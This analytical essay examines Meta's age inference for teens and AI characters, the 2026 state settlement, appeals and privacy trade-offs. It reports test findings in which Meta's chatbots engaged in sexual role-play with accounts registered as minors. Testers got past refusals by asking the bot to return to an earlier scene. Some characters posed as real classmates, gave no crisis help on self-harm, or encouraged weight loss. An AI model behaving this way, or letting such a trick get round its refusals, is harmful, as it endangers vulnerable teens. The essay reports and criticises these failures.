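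The judge left strict age verification requirements to lawmakers. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, summarises the order's age assurance terms, which mostly concern children under 13. Meta has two years to develop a model to find these children. It must demand proof of age from users it suspects are under 13, and flag their accounts for deletion if they do not provide it within 30 days. If the signals of a user's age are ambiguous, Meta must place the user in the younger age bracket until the user proves otherwise. It must also give school administrators a way to report accounts. None of these terms includes a maximum error rate.

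The order covers chatbots, unlike the settlement and New York's rules. It bars romantic or sexualised conversations with users under 18, and it bars adults from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions involving minors. Meta can enforce the rule for adults by checking the content of conversations. To enforce the rule for minors, it has to know who is under 18, and the model that the judge ordered is meant to detect only children under 13. For a 15-year-old who gave an adult birthday, Meta would presumably have to rely on the age prediction it already uses, and the order doesn't limit how many such teens Meta may miss.

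## What it costs when a teenager is taken for an adult

A teenager Meta takes for an adult, such as the 14-year-old who entered 1998 as her birth year, can still chat with any character Meta offers to adults. She probably also chats without the limits teens had before the pause. Meta has not stated this explicitly, but the limits Mosseri and Wang described applied only to users Meta knew or suspected were teens.

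| | Known teen, October 2025 | Known teen during the pause | Missed teen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | A limited group, for subjects such as education and sports | None | All those open to adults |
| Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders | Characters designed to avoid harmful discussion and point to help | No characters | Only the rules for adults |
| Romance | Ruled out | No characters | Whatever Meta allows adults |
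| Supervising parents | Could see whether the teen chatted with characters and cap daily app time | Can see topics raised with the assistant | See nothing |

According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), adults could engage in "romantic role-play" with both Meta's assistant and user-made characters in April 2025. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta cut minors off from personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" in August 2025. Each new restriction applied only to accounts that Meta treated as teens', so a teenager it took for an adult kept the same access as before.

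A teen whom Meta takes for an adult could still get some protection by mentioning her age in the chat. TechBriefly (2025), summarising documents that Business Insider obtained, reported that Meta's revised rules for the contractors who train its chatbots prohibit romantic role-play if the user is a minor. A chatbot trained on those rules should stop when a user writes that she is 14, whatever birthday is on the account. In April 2025, before the revised rules, the Journal found that the assistant often went along with romantic scenarios after a user had said they were underage. The new rules may have helped, but they can't protect a teen who never mentions her age.

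### What testers found

Wall Street Journal reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months, starting in January 2025, using accounts registered to people of different ages, including 13-year-olds on Instagram. The assistant and many user-made characters took part in sexual role-play, and the assistant did so even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. The chatbots often refused or changed the subject to something harmless, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking them to return to the earlier scene.

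Meta called the tests manipulative, and a spokesman said the use they portrayed was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". This is a fair objection to using the results to estimate how often the chatbots fail, because the reporters were looking for failures and ordinary teens may rarely meet them. But some 15-year-olds go looking for conversations they aren't supposed to have, and asking a chatbot to go back a scene takes no skill. Some characters tried to steer the conversation towards sexting without any persuading. One character, posing as a high-school student, told a reporter in Oakland that it lived there too and suggested meeting at a real café within six blocks of him.

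After seeing the findings, Meta made a separate version of the assistant that refused to go beyond kissing, for accounts registered to teenagers. This change also depended on the registered age, so it did not cover teenagers registered as adults.

Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published its own assessment, *Meta AI*, on 28 August 2025. Its testers used accounts with teen ages on Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and the standalone Meta AI app. The full assessment covers much more than sex. Testers disclosed active self-harm and got no crisis resources. A character gave further weight-loss advice to an account whose messages suggested a serious eating disorder. Some characters started role-play about drug use unprompted, and several claimed to be real people, including one that told a tester it had seen her "in the hallway".

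The testers also exported the chatbot's stored notes on one of these invented teens. The notes were mostly about hunger and losing weight, and left out that she loved her sister and liked history class. Notes like these could bring a teen back to the same subject each time she opens the app, which a single bad reply would not do.

Common Sense Media found Meta's filters for sexual content "much better" than before the earlier fixes, though they still missed some explicit role-play. Its examples are good evidence that these failures happened on accounts with teen ages, but it gives no rates to show how often. The organisation also campaigns on the issue, and a few weeks later Torney (2025) told a US Senate hearing on its behalf that Meta AI and other chatbots pose "unacceptable risks" to children and teens.

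NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for New Mexico as an expert, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. That was the worst result, and companies tend to write such test prompts to provoke failures, so a teen who asks a character for running tips would face a much lower risk. Still, Meta can't dismiss the results as a journalist's manipulation, because the tests were its own.

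### What Meta's rules allowed and its staff warned about

Meta's own rules allowed some of this behaviour. In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Horwitz revealed an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. The rulebook set the limits of what Meta would accept rather than describing ideal behaviour. As quoted by Global News, it allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

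eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* adds that a whole section dealt with users who describe themselves as children. That is the situation of a missed teen who mentions her age. Meta had considered it, and its answer at the time was to let the romantic conversation go on. The company later said that it had approved the passage in error. A spokesperson also called the examples in the Reuters report inaccurate and said they had since been removed, according to Nolan (2025).

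New Mexico filed documents in its case on 26 January 2026, three days after Meta announced the pause. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) carries Reuters' account of them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who are minors. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but the AI group's leaders had resisted, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions.

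The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, so his views appear only second-hand, and the accounts differ. In one message from February 2024, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted explicit conversations blocked for at least younger teens. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, cited this message in Meta's defence and accused the state of cherry-picking. The documents are stronger evidence of what the safety staff knew. The staff had identified the risk to minors around the time Meta released the chatbots, almost two years before the pause.

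### How teens use AI companions

Surveys suggest that talking to chatbots for company has become normal among American teenagers. In a Common Sense Media survey cited in Senator Edward Markey's letter to Meta, 72% of teens had used AI companions. About half use them regularly, according to *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that three in four teens use AI for companionship, including emotional support and conversations about mental health. That figure may be the 72% rounded up.

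None of these figures is specific to Meta's characters. The Journal reported in April 2025 that chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users. The people who did talk to the personas mostly wanted companionship, although Meta's staff had tried to interest them in using the personas to plan holidays and do history homework.

The effect of the conversations on teenagers is much harder to determine. A survey can show that teens who talk to characters every night are lonelier than others, but loneliness may be why they started. A longitudinal study, which follows the same teens over time, could show which came first. An experiment that gave some teens access at random and compared them with the rest would provide stronger evidence, but few ethics boards would let researchers give 14-year-olds access to characters like those the Journal tested.

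In April 2025 the Journal reported that rigorous academic studies of young users and existing AI personas were probably at least a year away. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how children relate to technology, told the paper it was too early to discuss meaningfully how chatbots might help or harm a child's development, but she thought unlimited access was risky at best. Eighteen months later, *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, still described the extent of the risks as "just emerging".

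Common Sense Media supports its warnings with research linking self-harm content, sexual content and heavy social media use to worse mental health. Most of that research is about social media. It is a reason to worry about chatbots that produce similar material, but it doesn't show how much harm AI characters do.

ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* describes two lawsuits that followed suicides. The family of a 14-year-old in Florida claimed that a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to AI personas, had encouraged self-harm. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT gave him instructions and emotional reinforcement before his death in April 2025. Both are allegations about other companies' products, and they show how serious the harm is that families attribute to chatbots, but not how common such outcomes are.

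Some evidence, of about the same quality, points to benefits too. Common Sense Media's testers thought no teenager should use Meta's chatbots, but they got affirming replies to questions about sexual orientation and gender identity. That could matter a good deal to a teen with nobody to ask at home. The chatbots also sometimes responded with appropriate concern when a tester described a difficulty. Many children use AI for schoolwork, according to ABC News, though the assistant helps with that as well as a character would.

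### Is a missed teen the graver error?

Many people take it for granted that missing a teen is worse than misflagging an adult. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Conversations with an AI character can do a teenager serious harm.
2. A teen who has access to the characters is more likely to suffer that harm.
3. The pause would have prevented it.
4. The teen would not have met the same harm somewhere else.

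The claim that serious harm is possible is well supported, since a chatbot that plays along with an eating disorder can hurt someone badly. But the risk varies widely among teenagers who are taken for adults. One who asks a wizard character for story ideas is probably fine, while one who is already starving herself is in real danger from replies like those the testers received. Meta can't tell from its age inference which of the two it has missed.

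Access to the characters raises the risk almost by definition, since nobody can have a bad conversation with a character they can't open. The argument depends on how much it raises the risk, which the tests don't measure. Meta's strongest reply is that the worst conversations are rare outside tests. But companionship was the main use of the personas, and the reported problems came from companion-like conversations, which weakens that reply.

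For some of the best-known evidence, the weakest of the four claims is that the pause would have prevented the harm. The Journal's findings on accounts registered to 13-year-olds concern the assistant, and Common Sense Media judged Meta's chatbot unacceptably risky in both "assistant" and "companion" mode. The pause leaves the assistant available even to users Meta correctly identifies as teens. Meta has since restricted the assistant, and the pause does remove the characters that pose as classmates or make romantic overtures. A teen taken for an adult gets neither that protection nor the teen version of the assistant.

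Meta's mistaking a teen for an adult does her less additional harm if she could easily have the same conversation in another app. Some other services have become stricter. Character.AI announced a ban on minors in October 2025, as Nolan reported, and OpenAI's teen accounts, introduced in August 2026, rule out romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. But Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions common among young people.

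The last three premises can go into one expression:

extra teens harmed = missed teens × (risk with access − risk without access)

A teen's risk without access to the characters includes any harm from the assistant and other companies' chatbots. In the earlier example with a million accounts, Meta missed 2,000 teens. If access raises a teen's risk of serious harm by 1 in 1,000, two more of those teens would be harmed, and if it raises the risk by 1 in 50, 40 more would be. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the difference in risk well enough to choose between them.

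How grave the error is also determines where Meta should set its cut-off. Suppose missing one teen is as bad as misflagging k adults, and the software gives an account a probability q of being a teen's. Leaving the account alone has an expected cost of q × k, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − q. Restricting is the better choice when

q > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off should be 50%. If missing one teen is as bad as misflagging nine adults, it should be 10%, and Meta should restrict many accounts that probably belong to adults. A cut-off of 80% makes sense only if misflagging one adult is as bad as missing four teens. Anyone who believes that missing a teen is much worse than misflagging an adult therefore has to accept a low cut-off, even though it will anger adults who are misflagged. These figures assume that the software's probabilities are accurate.

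The best reason to give more weight to teenagers mistaken for adults is that some of the harm may be permanent. Meta can restore access in minutes to an adult mistaken for a teenager, but it can't undo a teenager's suicide or the physical damage from months of starvation. Common Sense Media's findings on self-harm and eating disorders therefore support a lower cut-off more strongly than its finding that characters claim to be real, which may not hurt anyone.

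### What the ban costs teens whom Meta identifies correctly

The calculation counts a missed teen's access purely as a loss, but some teens may benefit from it. A shy 16-year-old might use a character to practise asking someone out, find it useful and come to no harm. If Meta correctly identified him as a teen, he would lose that benefit because of the ban, not because of a software error. Better age prediction would make such losses more common.

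Teens who gave Meta their real birthday lost fairly little. They never had the full range of characters, and they can still use the assistant. A teen who used a running-coach character, for example, can ask the assistant for a training plan and get much the same advice.

Teenagers who had given Meta an adult birthday had more to lose from the pause than other teenagers, and probably more to gain. Until Meta suspected them, they could use the adult characters, including the romantic ones. When Meta identifies one of them, she loses access to every character at once. If the characters were harming her, she is among the teenagers the pause protects most. But she may also lose her only confidant without warning, at an age when some people take such a loss very hard.

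Girouard-Hallam thought that if companion chatbots have a place in young people's lives, "it is in moderation". The pause doesn't offer that. The parental controls Meta promised in October 2025 would have come closer, since a parent could have blocked one character and left the others. Without those controls, teens identified as teens have no access, while those taken for adults have unsupervised access. This makes the error look more serious than it would if Meta offered something in between.

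### When Meta already suspected the user's age

Mistaking a teenager for an adult can also cost Meta money, and the amount may depend on what the company knew. Relevant evidence includes internal emails about whether Meta knew its characters could harm minors, and any age estimate that gave it reason to think a particular user was a minor.

Suppose Meta estimates an 85% chance that the 14-year-old is a teenager but leaves her with the adult characters because its cut-off is 90%, and one of the characters encourages her to harm herself. Her parents sue, and their lawyer obtains the estimate. Meta can reply that every system needs a cut-off and that 15 in 100 accounts with that score belong to adults. The lawyer can answer that Meta could have withheld just the characters from anyone above 50%, without restricting the rest of the account, and that adults who lost the characters by mistake would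 have lost little. A jury may find that persuasive, especially after reading what Meta's own safety staff had written.

Meta would have a stronger defense if it had flagged the girl and she had then passed a selfie check, because it would have acted on its suspicion by asking for proof. If she had told the AI character that she was 14, its defense would be weaker. The message would be on Meta's servers, though Meta has not said that it uses chats with AI to estimate age. A court would have to decide whether telling a chatbot her age counts as notice to the company that runs it.

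Meta could also struggle to argue that it had not been warned. A letter dated 27 May 2025 on the website of the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) raised the problem of AI personas and minors with the company and cited the Journal's tests. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that the state cases against Meta relied heavily on the company's internal research and communications.

New Mexico won the first jury verdict against Meta in a child safety case, as Gioino notes. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed one young user, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026). That case was not about AI characters, but it shows that a single user can win. The 2026 settlement leaves such individual claims open. A miss rate below the settlement's ceiling might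 help Meta argue that its system was reasonable, but it would not explain why Meta ignored an 85% estimate.

States may also target chatbots next. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). In New Mexico, an 85% estimate could be enough to require the restriction if the court's rule on ambiguous age signals survives Meta's appeal and covers teens as well as younger children.

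Any rule that depends on what a company knew gives it a reason to know less, because a company that never estimates ages has no 85% estimate in its records that could be held against it. The release of privacy claims that ComplexDiscovery describes eases this problem for data on children under 13, but not for estimates about 15-year-olds. The settlement's deletion rule might also leave Meta with a record of the result "adult" but not of the 85% estimate.

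The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, argues that if a system's output disproportionately reaches minors, the company should have to show that it isn't using prohibited practices on them. Protection would then no longer depend on what the company claims to know about an individual child, and Meta would gain little by pointing to the birthday on an account or a score below the cut-off. It would have to make the characters safe enough for the teens it mistakes for adults, and adults would get those safer characters too.

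## What it costs when an adult is taken for a teenager

If Meta's flag controlled only the AI characters, an adult flagged by mistake would lose one optional feature. She could still post, message her friends and use the assistant. Most adults probably wouldn't mind much, but some would miss the characters badly, especially those who talked to the same one every evening. Anyone who had built characters in AI Studio might also lose access to it.

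But Meta moves suspected teens into Teen Accounts, so the adult loses the characters along with a good deal else.

### What else comes with the flag

Fortune reported in 2025 that Teen Accounts are private by default and accept messages only from people the user follows or is already connected to. If a 22-year-old assistant coach has just opened an account for his team and Meta flags him as a teenager, parents have to ask to follow the account before they can see the fixtures, and the mother of a new player can't message him until he follows her.

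His feed changes too, because Meta limits teens to material it considers suitable for ages 13 and up (Meta, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria*, 2025). He presumably also gets the teen version of the assistant.

According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*, users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. An adult whom Meta takes for 15 would therefore need a parent, but one it takes for 17 may be able to loosen some of them alone.

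The 2026 settlement adds time limits for "teen users", whom *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes as people with an actual or Meta-predicted age of 13 to 17. An adult whom Meta predicts to be 16 therefore faces the same limits under the agreement as an actual teenager. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office expected the account protections to arrive over four to six months, which would be between late December 2026 and late February 2027.

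| What the adult gets | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| No AI characters | Worldwide | Already in force |
| Private account, restricted messages, 13+ content | Where Meta applies Teen Accounts | Already in force |
| Option of a chronological feed | Settling states | By about late December 2026 |
| Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook together | Settling states | Late December 2026 to late February 2027 |
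| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Settling states | Late December 2026 to late February 2027 |
| No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school-year weekdays | Settling states | Late December 2026 to late February 2027 |

The two-hour limit is a hard cap, after which only direct messages and the settings work, according to IAPP. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it. *Meta Owes the Rest of the World Its Teen Protections* (Dad, 2026) notes that messaging is also exempt from the night and school-hour restrictions, and that the two-hour limit and night block run for five years at first.

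Two hours a day may be plenty for an adult who only looks at friends' holiday photos. Someone who sells clothes through Instagram could use them up by lunchtime, and a nurse who finishes a late shift at midnight would find the app closed.

Only a parent can lift the daily limit and the night block, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The user first has to link the account to a parent's through Meta's supervision tools. EFF lists what the parent can then see, including how long the user spends on the app and the usernames of the user's connections and of people who message the user. A 22-year-old taken for a teenager would have to accept this monitoring to have the restrictions lifted this way. EFF also doubts that Meta can reliably tell who is really a user's parent, so a flatmate could perhaps pose as his, but proving his age is more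 sensible.

These extra losses affect where Meta should set its cut-off, because the cut-off now decides more than who can use the AI characters. In the earlier calculation, if missing one teen was as bad as misflagging nine adults, Meta should have restricted any account with more than a 10% chance of being a teen's. If that figure assumed that adults lost only the characters, and a full Teen Account is three times as bad for an adult, then missing one teen is only as bad as misflagging three adults, and the cut-off rises to 25%. But a Teen Account also protects real teens from more than the characters, which lowers the cut-off. Whether it ends up above or below 10% depends on whether the harm to misflagged adults or the benefit to teens grows by the larger factor.

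### The way back to an adult account

An adult first has to find out what happened. Meta's notice asks the user to review the new settings. Ruchica S's *Instagram's AI Thinks You're a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?* advises starting with that notice and following any instructions it gives for confirming age. If there are none, the user should check the date of birth on the account, correct it if it is wrong, and otherwise report the mistake through Instagram's support hub. Correcting a birthday is a separate procedure from contesting a teen classification, and most wrongly flagged adults already had the correct birthday on their account.

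The next step is evidence of age, such as Yoti's selfie check or an identity document. According to eSafety's *Information from age-restricted platforms*, people aged 16 and over who wrongly lose accounts under Australia's social media ban can send Yoti either a video selfie or a government document, and Yoti deletes the information after the check. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that when ChatGPT's age-verification process began rolling out, a wrongly flagged user had to give the company Persona both a government document and a selfie.

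The user then waits for a decision. Before Meta launched its adult classifier for this purpose, PhoneArena reported that the company was still refining the appeal process. The settlement now gives users in the settling states a right to appeal. The clause EFF quotes requires Meta to give people who say it mistook them for minors a clear and conspicuous way to appeal, decide "in a timely manner" and tell them the basis for the decision.

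The clause doesn't set a number of days, require a person to review the appeal, or require Meta to lift the restrictions while it decides. The requirement to give a reason could be the most useful part, since an adult who learns that Meta relied on her selfie knows to try a document instead. She wouldn't learn that from a reply that "our systems indicate you may be a teen."

The settlement limits attempts, including failed ones, to three in 24 hours, four in a month and six in two years. A 19-year-old who fails three selfie checks in one evening would have one more attempt that month and, after that, two for the rest of the two years. If the selfie check has a challenge age of 25, she will probably fail every time, and she could use up her attempts unless somebody tells her to use a document instead.

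The limits are meant to stop teens from retrying until the check passes them by mistake. When a selfie puts someone between 18 and the challenge age, Meta could ask for a document straight away instead of counting the selfie as a failure. This would spare many adults a failed attempt, and few minors would get through because they would need a document too.

An adult who refuses an age check stays restricted. Under the settlement, users whom Meta previously assessed as adults but now thinks are probably teens may decline another check, but Meta then treats them as teens.

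An adult may be flagged again even after a successful appeal. The appeal corrects the coach's age, but his account is still full of captions about the under-15 league, and Meta regularly reruns its software. The settlement also requires Meta to monitor adult accounts for signs that the user tricked an earlier age check, and to ask for another check if the user probably did. A sensible system would record that his passport was verified and not check him again. A passed selfie check is weaker evidence, and an adult whose account looks like a teenager's might well have to take more than one.

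### How many adults appeal

In a May 2026 post, Meta said it had moved millions of accounts into Teen Accounts, but it didn't say how many appeals it had received or how many had succeeded. The success rate can't be inferred from Meta's September 2025 statement that more than nine out of ten active teen accounts on Instagram remained in protections against unwanted content. That figure includes all the teens who gave their real age, who vastly outnumber any misflagged adults, and it excludes adults who won an appeal, because they would no longer have teen accounts.

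The number who appeal matters as much as the number who win. In the example with a million accounts, Meta misflagged 9,800 adults. Suppose that 40% of them appeal and 90% of those succeed:

adults still restricted = 9,800 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 6,272

A more conspicuous appeal button would help more of these adults than a better selfie check. Even if every appeal succeeded, 5,880 adults would still be restricted because they never appealed. Only 2,744 would still be restricted if Meta persuaded 80% to appeal and left its decisions as they were.

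Some people who don't appeal have lost nothing they care about, so these totals overstate the harm. Others may not have understood the notice, or may have understandably taken a request for a passport to be a scam.

A data breach at Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, gives a rough idea of how many people contest decisions about their age. In October 2025 Discord said the breach may have exposed photos of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. A vendor had used the photos to review age-related appeals, ComplexDiscovery reports. Some of these users were probably minors, and the figure covers only people whose documents were in the vendor's system, so it is not a count of misflagged adults. But it suggests that disputes over age are routine on a large service.

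### The adults with the most trouble

Young adults are more likely than older adults to be wrongly flagged as teenagers, and more likely to need a document to correct the mistake.

According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, argued in March 2025 that facial age estimation is difficult to rely on because it gives a range. If the software puts someone between 15 and 19, the company still can't tell whether she is 18, so it may require a document check.

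Bhatia also argued that the software is more likely to misjudge trans and nonbinary people, people of colour, and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. The test results described earlier support part of this. Misjudgements harm the adults whom the software judges to be younger than they are, while overestimates can work in an adult's favour.

Some adults lack suitable documents, in some cases because they have never needed a passport or a driving licence. Bhatia points out that parents often keep teenagers' passports and birth certificates. Many people who have just turned 18 are in the same position, and those who have left home after a quarrel may have no way of getting their documents back.

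These difficulties fall on the same people. Suppose that 10% of misflagged adults fail the selfie check and 10% have no usable document. If the two problems were independent, 1% would have both and be unable to prove their age either way. If the people without documents are mostly 18 and 19, and nearly everyone of that age fails the selfie check, the share could be close to 10%. The average rate of each problem would be 10% in both cases, so it would not show how many adults have both.

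The only remedy left for this group is to wait, but an adult whose birthday Meta doesn't believe has no set date for regaining the AI characters. A 17-year-old whom Meta identifies correctly regains them at 18, provided Meta has her real birthday.

### What happened to Discord's identity documents

The Discord breach shows how a dispute about age can put a user's identity documents at risk. To contest a decision, users sent in a photo of a government document, which went into the system of the outside company that handled appeals. Attackers got into that system, and Discord had to tell about 70,000 people that strangers might have their documents.

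The theft exposed people who had sent Discord identity documents to correct their age status, but not those who accepted the restriction or were never asked for proof. The company needed only to know whether a user was an adult, but a photo of the document might also show a full name, an address and a document number that a fraudster could use. The photo can also connect an anonymous account to a legal name.

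How many documents a thief can take depends largely on how long the company keeps them:

documents in storage = documents received per day × days kept

If a company received 100 documents a day and deleted none, it would have 70,000 after 700 days. If it deleted each one after a day, it would have about 100. These rates are invented, not Discord's, but they illustrate why a deletion rule can do more than stronger security. Deletion still wouldn't help the hundred people whose documents were there on the day of the attack.

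The settlement requires Meta or a vendor to queue age-check data for deletion as soon as it has established a user's age status, and to delete the data within "a reasonable period of time". EFF objects that the agreement doesn't say how long that is. Meta may also keep metadata about which age-check method a user went through, to detect tricks. EFF describes this as a 90-day allowance, but in the text it quotes, the 90 days begin only when Meta no longer needs the metadata.

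The rule covers data that Meta collects solely to check ages. Age inference mostly uses likes, friends and posts, which Meta already keeps for other reasons, so it creates no new store of documents that could be stolen, but it also leaves Meta very little to delete. An adult hands over more information when she appeals than when Meta flags her.

### EFF's privacy objection

EFF thinks the settlement is bad for everyone who uses Instagram or Facebook, adults included. Its first privacy objection is that Meta must assess the age of every user in the settling states, though only a minority are teens. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office responds that the framework won't require anyone to submit government identification or other sensitive information. That is a good answer for most adults, since Meta will probably class a 45-year-old with an old account as an adult without asking her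 anything. It may be less reassuring to a 19-year-old wrongly flagged as under 18. She doesn't have to show a passport, but if her selfie fails the age check, she may be put in a Teen Account unless she does.

EFF also argues that age checks threaten anonymity. Meta has long wanted app stores to verify ages instead and pass the result to apps. In its May post, Meta called this "centralized, consistent, and privacy-preserving" and said that 88% of American parents support it. A single check by Apple would create fewer copies of a user's passport than separate checks by twenty apps. But someone would still have to collect proof of age, and parents' support doesn't show that the approach protects anonymity.

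The agreement also subjects adults to surveillance. It commits Meta to monitoring them for signs that they are really teens, and to matching accounts by device, phone number and email address to find duplicates. EFF says this pushes Meta to collect and analyse more about its users when the states should have pressed for less. EPIC, another privacy group, called the deal "an important step forward", though one that leaves more to do. EFF's complaint is strongest as a point about the future, because a company under a court order to look for teenagers posing as adults can't easily decide to monitor its users less. The increase may be modest at first, since Meta already had matching models of this kind.

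The data could also reach thieves or governments. The settlement requires encryption and industry-standard security, which reduce the risk of theft but do not eliminate it. It has no comparable protection against government access. EFF points out that the attorneys general did not promise to avoid seeking the data themselves. The clause restricting Meta's use of retained data also exempts "legally required" uses, which would presumably include complying with a valid court order.

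### CDT's free-expression objection

Fortune (2026) reported that Kate Ruane, who directs CDT's Free Expression Project, welcomed the new tools for families but warned that the settlement would "subject all users to invasive age assurance" and limit children's access to content regardless of their individual needs. The argument can be extended to adults, some of whom will be wrongly given teen settings that hide lawful material, and some of those will accept the settings because they don't want to submit an image of their face or a document.

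Meta's teen settings are meant to keep some lawful material from teenagers, but they do so imprecisely. EFF says that Meta has used its rule on restricted goods to justify removing information about abortion medication, and has applied its nudity rule inconsistently to posts about breast cancer and testicular self-examination. A 19-year-old placed in the teen settings by mistake might need any of this information. She can look for it elsewhere online, so she loses less than she would under a ban on reading it, but she may not know what her feed has left out.

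The officials and Meta mostly defend the restrictions by their effect on children. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the changes would "reduce the risk of harm" from Meta's platforms, according to OPB. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework would let parents "easily manage how their children access our platforms", as ESG Dive reported. Neither statement addresses adults mistaken for teenagers, who have no use for parental controls. These adults have a right of appeal, but how much it helps them depends on details the settlement leaves to Meta. Some critics, meanwhile, think the restrictions don't go far enough.

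Some adults will certainly decide that an appeal isn't worth it. A month after Discord's announcement, PiunikaWeb found privacy-conscious ChatGPT users sceptical of OpenAI's promise to delete their data immediately. The number of people who stay silent or go without access for this reason is unknown, and the number who complain in public is a poor guide.

One criticism Calvert lists is that some of these changes would violate the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government, if a law imposed them. The usual reply is that Meta agreed to the changes, and a private company may set rules for its own service. EFF is not persuaded, because state officials can now sue Meta over how it applies its content rules to teens, and a cautious company might hide more than the agreement requires.

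The constitutional objection is weaker against the pause on AI characters, because Meta chose that restriction itself, months before the settlement, and no state ordered it. An adult who loses an AI running coach or wizard by mistake can reasonably complain about Meta's software as a customer. The constitutional argument is about the feed, the night block and the two-hour limit, which the same flag triggers.

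## Whether inferred age can enforce a ban on one feature

A feature-level ban takes one part of a service away from some users and leaves them the rest. A 15-year-old under Meta's pause loses the AI characters but keeps her account, her friends and the AI assistant. Australia bans under-16s from the whole service, so she could not have an Instagram account there. A company can also keep a feature and tone it down for teens. Meta did this until the pause by offering them a limited selection of characters, and OpenAI does it with ChatGPT's teen accounts.

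For a company that has to guess ages, the main difference between banning teenagers from a whole service and banning them from one feature is how much an adult loses when the guess is wrong. If the software mistakes an adult for a 15-year-old, a ban on the whole service cuts her off from her photos and contacts until she proves her age. A ban on one feature takes away only a chatbot, and a restricted version of the chatbot perhaps removes only its flirting. The company can therefore act on a less certain guess when an adult would lose less.

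### How sure Meta should be before it blocks

The earlier calculation expressed the harm of missing a teen as a number of misflagged adults. Treating the two harms separately shows what happens when a misflagged adult loses less. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a teen, C the harm of misflagging an adult, and M the harm of missing a teen.

The number of adults in the earlier rule is M ÷ C, so Meta should block the account when

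p > C ÷ (C + M)

If missing a teen is 19 times as bad as misflagging an adult, the cut-off for treating a user as a teen is a probability of 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If it is three times as bad, the cut-off is 25%. Both ratios are illustrative because nobody has measured how bad either error is.

Both costs change when Meta restricts more than the characters. The invented numbers in this table treat the characters as unusually risky for teens and fairly unimportant to adults:

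| What Meta restricts | Cost to a misflagged adult | Cost of missing a teen | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI characters only | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| The rest of the Teen Account | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Both, under a single flag | 6 | 34 | 15% |

An account with a 10% chance of being a teen's is left alone under the single flag but loses only the characters under separate cut-offs. An account with a 20% chance gets the full set of restrictions under the single flag. Separate cut-offs would remove only its characters, so the four in five such users who are adults would keep their normal feeds and messages. If the harms add up as in the table, two cut-offs can't do worse than one, because Meta could always set them to the same number.

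Someone who cares more about strangers messaging teens than about chatbots could give the rest of the Teen Account the lower cut-off instead. That would be justified if they rated the harm of missing a teen there above 95 on this scale.

A 5% cut-off would treat some adults as teens. Among accounts that score just above it, 19 out of 20 belong to adults. An account also needs very little evidence to reach 5%. In the worked example, 2% of accounts with adult birthdays belong to teens, so one signal that is 2.6 times as common among those teens as among adults lifts an average account to 5%. Being offline during school hours might be enough, and that could also flag teachers. Reaching 25% takes evidence about 16 times as common among teens.

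The low cut-off does help with brand-new accounts. If at least 5% of those with adult birthdays belong to teens, Meta should withhold the characters from every such account until it has some evidence that the user is an adult.

Meta has not said whether it uses a separate cut-off for the characters. Its public descriptions suggest a single flag for all teen restrictions. Roya News' *“Meta” expands protections for minors* mentions no step in which a doubtful account loses one feature before the rest. Meta could restrict a single feature, as the Facebook Dating example shows, but it may not want to explain to many adults why their characters have gone.

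### Second accounts and borrowed accounts

Even a well-chosen cut-off applies to one account at a time, and a teen may have access to several. The main countermeasure in the 2026 settlement is account linking, which matches accounts by device, phone number and email address. Meta says that when it detects more than one account, it will apply the daily time limit to the teen's combined use, and that it will notify parents when a teen links a secondary account. It has not said that it will remove the characters from every linked account, although that would be the obvious use of the same matching.

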